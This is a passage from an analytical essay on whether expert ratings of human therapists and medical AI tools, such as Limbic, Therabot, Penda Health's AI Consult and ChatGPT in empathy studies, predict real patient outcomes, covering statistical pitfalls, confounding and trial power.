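One possible reason for the weak correlations is that researchers rarely study bad therapists. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of therapy for anxious young people, every therapist's average competence score was above the minimum for adequate work. Clinical trials also train and supervise their therapists, which makes them more alike. If the correlation among all therapists is *R*, and the scores of the therapists in a study are only *u* times as spread out, the study should find a correlation of about

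*uR* / √(1 − *R*² + *u*²*R*²)

With an *R* of 0.30 and half the usual spread, the correlation would be 0.16, close to the 0.17 that Power and colleagues found. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes* describes a study by Branson and colleagues that fits this explanation. The most competent tenth of therapists had the best results and the least competent tenth had the worst, but outcomes did not improve steadily with competence. Ratings may therefore be better at identifying very good and very poor therapists than at ranking those in between.

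Noisy ratings weaken correlations too. If ratings have a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.34 would appear as 0.17. Researchers who tested the *Norwegian Version of the Cognitive Therapy Adherence and Competence Scale* found no link between its scores and outcomes, and suggested that the scale's uncertain reliability and the study's low statistical power might explain why.

Therapists may also work harder with patients who are struggling. In *Therapist-patient correspondence in internet-based CBT for chronic pain*, patients who improved by at least 30% received fewer of the therapist behaviours that the researchers counted. The researchers think the therapists were adapting to what each patient needed. Useful effort can then appear ineffective, because the patients doing worst receive the most of it. A cooperative patient can create the opposite bias by making an average therapist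 look skilful.

Finally, the scales may not measure what helps patients. Bergvall and colleagues cite a review of 72 studies of cognitive behavioural therapy in which the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between patient and therapist, correlated with outcomes at 0.20. In Webb's review, the link between competence and outcomes was weaker in studies that controlled for alliance. Some of what raters score as technical skill may therefore matter only because it comes with a good relationship.

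These explanations have different implications for AI. If the therapists were all fairly good, ratings could still help detect a dangerous chatbot. If the scales don't measure what helps patients, the problem is worse for AI than for people. A therapist who is good at setting an agenda has usually also learned many things that no scale lists, whereas a developer can write a prompt that targets the scale's items and little else.

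### Recovery among Limbic's users

Clinicians scored Limbic's AI above human therapists in a randomised comparison, but it involved single sessions and so couldn't show whether anyone recovered. Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 people who used the company's app in everyday life. Some used it for general wellbeing in North America, while others were UK patients of NHS Talking Therapies who used it to supplement sessions with a human therapist.

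The Limbic Layer, the company's clinical reasoning system, is most active during structured therapeutic sessions and does little during open conversation, so some people had much more exposure to it than others. Greater exposure was associated with higher clinical quality scores and better user feedback. After about ten weeks, 52% of those with the highest exposure had recovered, compared with 33% of those with lower exposure.

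This result links rated quality to recovery in a large group of real users, but it doesn't show that the Limbic Layer caused the recovery. People's exposure depended partly on what they did in the app, and someone who completes structured exercises is probably more motivated than someone who chats for a while and leaves. Suppose that 60% of motivated users and 25% of the others recover, whatever the software does. If motivated users made up 77% of the high-exposure group and 23% of the lower-exposure group, the recovery rates would be 52% and 33%, the same as those observed.

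Other differences could have the same effect. People with milder symptoms may find the exercises easier and also start closer to recovery. Some of the NHS patients may have had better therapists who also encouraged them to use the app. Rollwage and colleagues describe their analysis as an examination of dose and response, but a steady increase in recovery with exposure wouldn't rule out these explanations, because motivation could increase with exposure too.

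The quality scores may also partly reflect the type of session, because scales for cognitive behavioural therapy reward structure and the Limbic Layer is most active in structured sessions. Limbic could test whether the layer helps people recover by switching it on for a random half of new users and comparing recovery rates in the two groups, counting those who stop using the app.

### Trials with both ratings and outcomes

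Trials that measure results for the people helped are rare. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a systematic review of language models in mental health care, included 55 papers. Only four assessed effects on treatment or its outcomes, and only two of those included people with a diagnosis. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites another review, which found that only 16% of chatbot interventions based on language models had been rigorously tested for clinical efficacy.

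The best-known exception is a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot, with 210 participants. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* (Kabrel, 2025) reports that depression fell by about 0.8 standard deviations at eight weeks. This is evidence that a chatbot can reduce symptoms. To learn whether panel ratings predict that benefit, researchers would have to have the conversations rated and check whether higher ratings went with greater improvement.

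The fullest evidence on both ratings and outcomes comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to check the clinician's notes during a visit and gives a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Most of the research team came from Penda and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o ran the tool, but independent physicians rated the care. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

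A randomised trial then tested AI Consult with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. According to the medical news service ReachMD, treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it. The University of Birmingham reported in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that clinicians with the tool made better decisions and wrote better notes, but short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly.

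The trial was too small to establish that the improvements in rated care were worthless. If 16% fewer diagnostic errors led to 16% fewer treatment failures, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%. With about 4,850 patients in each of two groups, the trial would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting that drop. An 80% chance would require around 28,000 patients per group, and more still because each clinician treats many patients. The trial does make a large short-term benefit unlikely.

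Care may also have improved less than the ratings indicate. The physicians in the earlier study judged visits from the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete that record. Some of the 32% drop in history-taking errors could come from clinicians writing down questions they would have asked anyway.

The Swedish trial by Hlynsson and colleagues, which compared AI and therapist feedback for social anxiety, allows a looser comparison. A psychologist checked every AI message before patients received it. At the end of treatment, the AI group scored 1.15 points worse on a 68-point symptom scale, with a 95% interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. The interval extended past the non-inferiority margin of 3.32 points that the researchers had set, so they could not conclude that the AI was as good.

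The Swedish trial did not include expert ratings of the feedback, but patients who received AI feedback did not report a stronger alliance than those who received human feedback. In the Danish study by Lamm and colleagues, clinicians rated similar messages and found the AI's more empathetic. The two studies used different models and treated different conditions, so this is only weak evidence that the clinicians' preference might not carry over to patients.

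The Swedish trial also shows how difficult it is to detect the effect of better messages. Patients who received feedback did no better than those who worked through the same programme alone, although only 20 of the 44 people who worked alone completed the final questionnaire. If feedback adds little, improving it can't help much. And if the correlation of 0.17 for human competence also applied here, messages rated one standard deviation better would reduce symptoms by only about 2 points, well within the trial's margin of error.

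The closest evidence on decisions comes from the British experiment with members of the public, in which chatbots working alone on the written cases did far better than the people who consulted them.

### Who feels the empathy?

Researchers have compared AI and professionals on empathy more often than on almost any other quality. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. Raters judged AI replies more empathetic in 13 of them, and the two exceptions were both in dermatology. Thirteen of the 15 studies, all on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, had suitable data for pooling, and their average difference was 0.87 standard deviations in ChatGPT's favour. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would have a 73% chance of being rated more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one.

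The results behind the average varied widely, from 0.99 standard deviations in the dermatologists' favour to 2.08 in ChatGPT's. For GPT-4 alone, the average lead was 1.03 standard deviations, but given the published variation, another similar study could plausibly find a lead anywhere from zero to about 2.1.

None of the raters had asked the questions or received the replies as part of their own care. Many were health professionals, while others were laypeople, students or patients standing in for the person who wrote the message. Most studies used a single question, typically scored from 1 to 5, and only one used a validated empathy questionnaire. The raters judged only text, so tone of voice and body language played no part. The professionals were replying to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two studies.

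The study with the validated questionnaire found the smallest lead for ChatGPT in the pool, at 0.15 standard deviations. People with multiple sclerosis scored answers from GPT-3.5 and neurologists to questions about the disease. We can't tell from one study whether the lead was small because of the questionnaire, the raters or unusually good answers from the neurologists.

An outside rater can judge whether a reply expresses empathy, but only the person who receives it can say whether they felt understood. Suppose a woman writes that her biopsy was clear and asks when she can swim again, and a chatbot replies that the wait must have been terrifying. A rater may give this reply 5 out of 5 for empathy, but if the woman wasn't frightened, she may feel that the chatbot wasn't listening.

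Professionals' ratings can also be a poor guide to patients' ratings. In one study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, rheumatologists and people with lupus rated the same kinds of answers. The rheumatologists rated ChatGPT significantly higher only for answers in Chinese, while the patients did so only for answers in English.

Howcroft and colleagues note that empathetic care can reduce pain and distress, but say it is uncertain whether the empathy for which ChatGPT was rated higher would affect patients' health. For that to happen, patients would have to notice the empathy that raters saw, and it would have to affect them as empathy from a person does.

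A second meta-analysis, by Richter and colleagues, adds little new evidence for the lead in empathy. It pooled four studies and found a difference of 1.02 standard deviations, but it is inconsistent about which four. One list includes the Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues, while another replaces it with a study of bowel disease that found almost no difference in empathy. Howcroft's estimates for the studies that both reviews cover average about 1.08 for the list with the Reddit study and about 0.6 for the other. The 1.02 figure therefore probably includes the Reddit study, in which case all four studies were already in Howcroft's review.

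Richter and colleagues' wider review includes some evidence that comes closer to measuring patient outcomes. In one Chinese study, patients scored an average of 7.98 out of 10 for comprehension with pathology reports simplified by GPT-4, compared with 5.23 with standard reports. Doctors also needed 10 minutes instead of 35 to explain the results. Understanding a report benefits patients, but this study was not a randomised trial.

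Other studies in the review suggest that empathy ratings don't reliably indicate whether an answer is useful or safe. Raters found ChatGPT's answers to questions about autism more empathetic than physicians' answers, but they found the physicians' answers more useful and preferred them more often. In a German study, patients could not identify the answers that physicians had marked as potentially harmful.

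### Errors that matter without proof of harm

A defender of panels can reply that care doesn't always have to be judged by its outcomes. If a chatbot recommends penicillin to someone who has said she is allergic to it, the advice is wrong even if she ignores it. Failing to ask a suicidal person about his safety is also wrong, even if he recovers. Clinicians can recognise these errors immediately, whereas a trial might need tens of thousands of people to show the harm.

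The Kenyan results support this argument. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in roughly 55% of visits without AI Consult, yet only 4.3% of patients in that group said they were not feeling better. Most people with a cough or a mild infection recover whatever the clinician does. But errors can still do harm that a 14-day follow-up can't detect. An unnecessary antibiotic, which the tool can flag, may leave the patient feeling fine while contributing to drug resistance that harms someone else years later.

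The argument works best for specific errors that clinicians agree are errors. It is much weaker for a lead of a few tenths of a point in overall quality or empathy, because no professional standard separates an acceptable 4.3 from an unacceptable 4.1. Being treated kindly also matters in itself, even if it doesn't change anyone's symptoms, but researchers who want to measure that should ask the patients.
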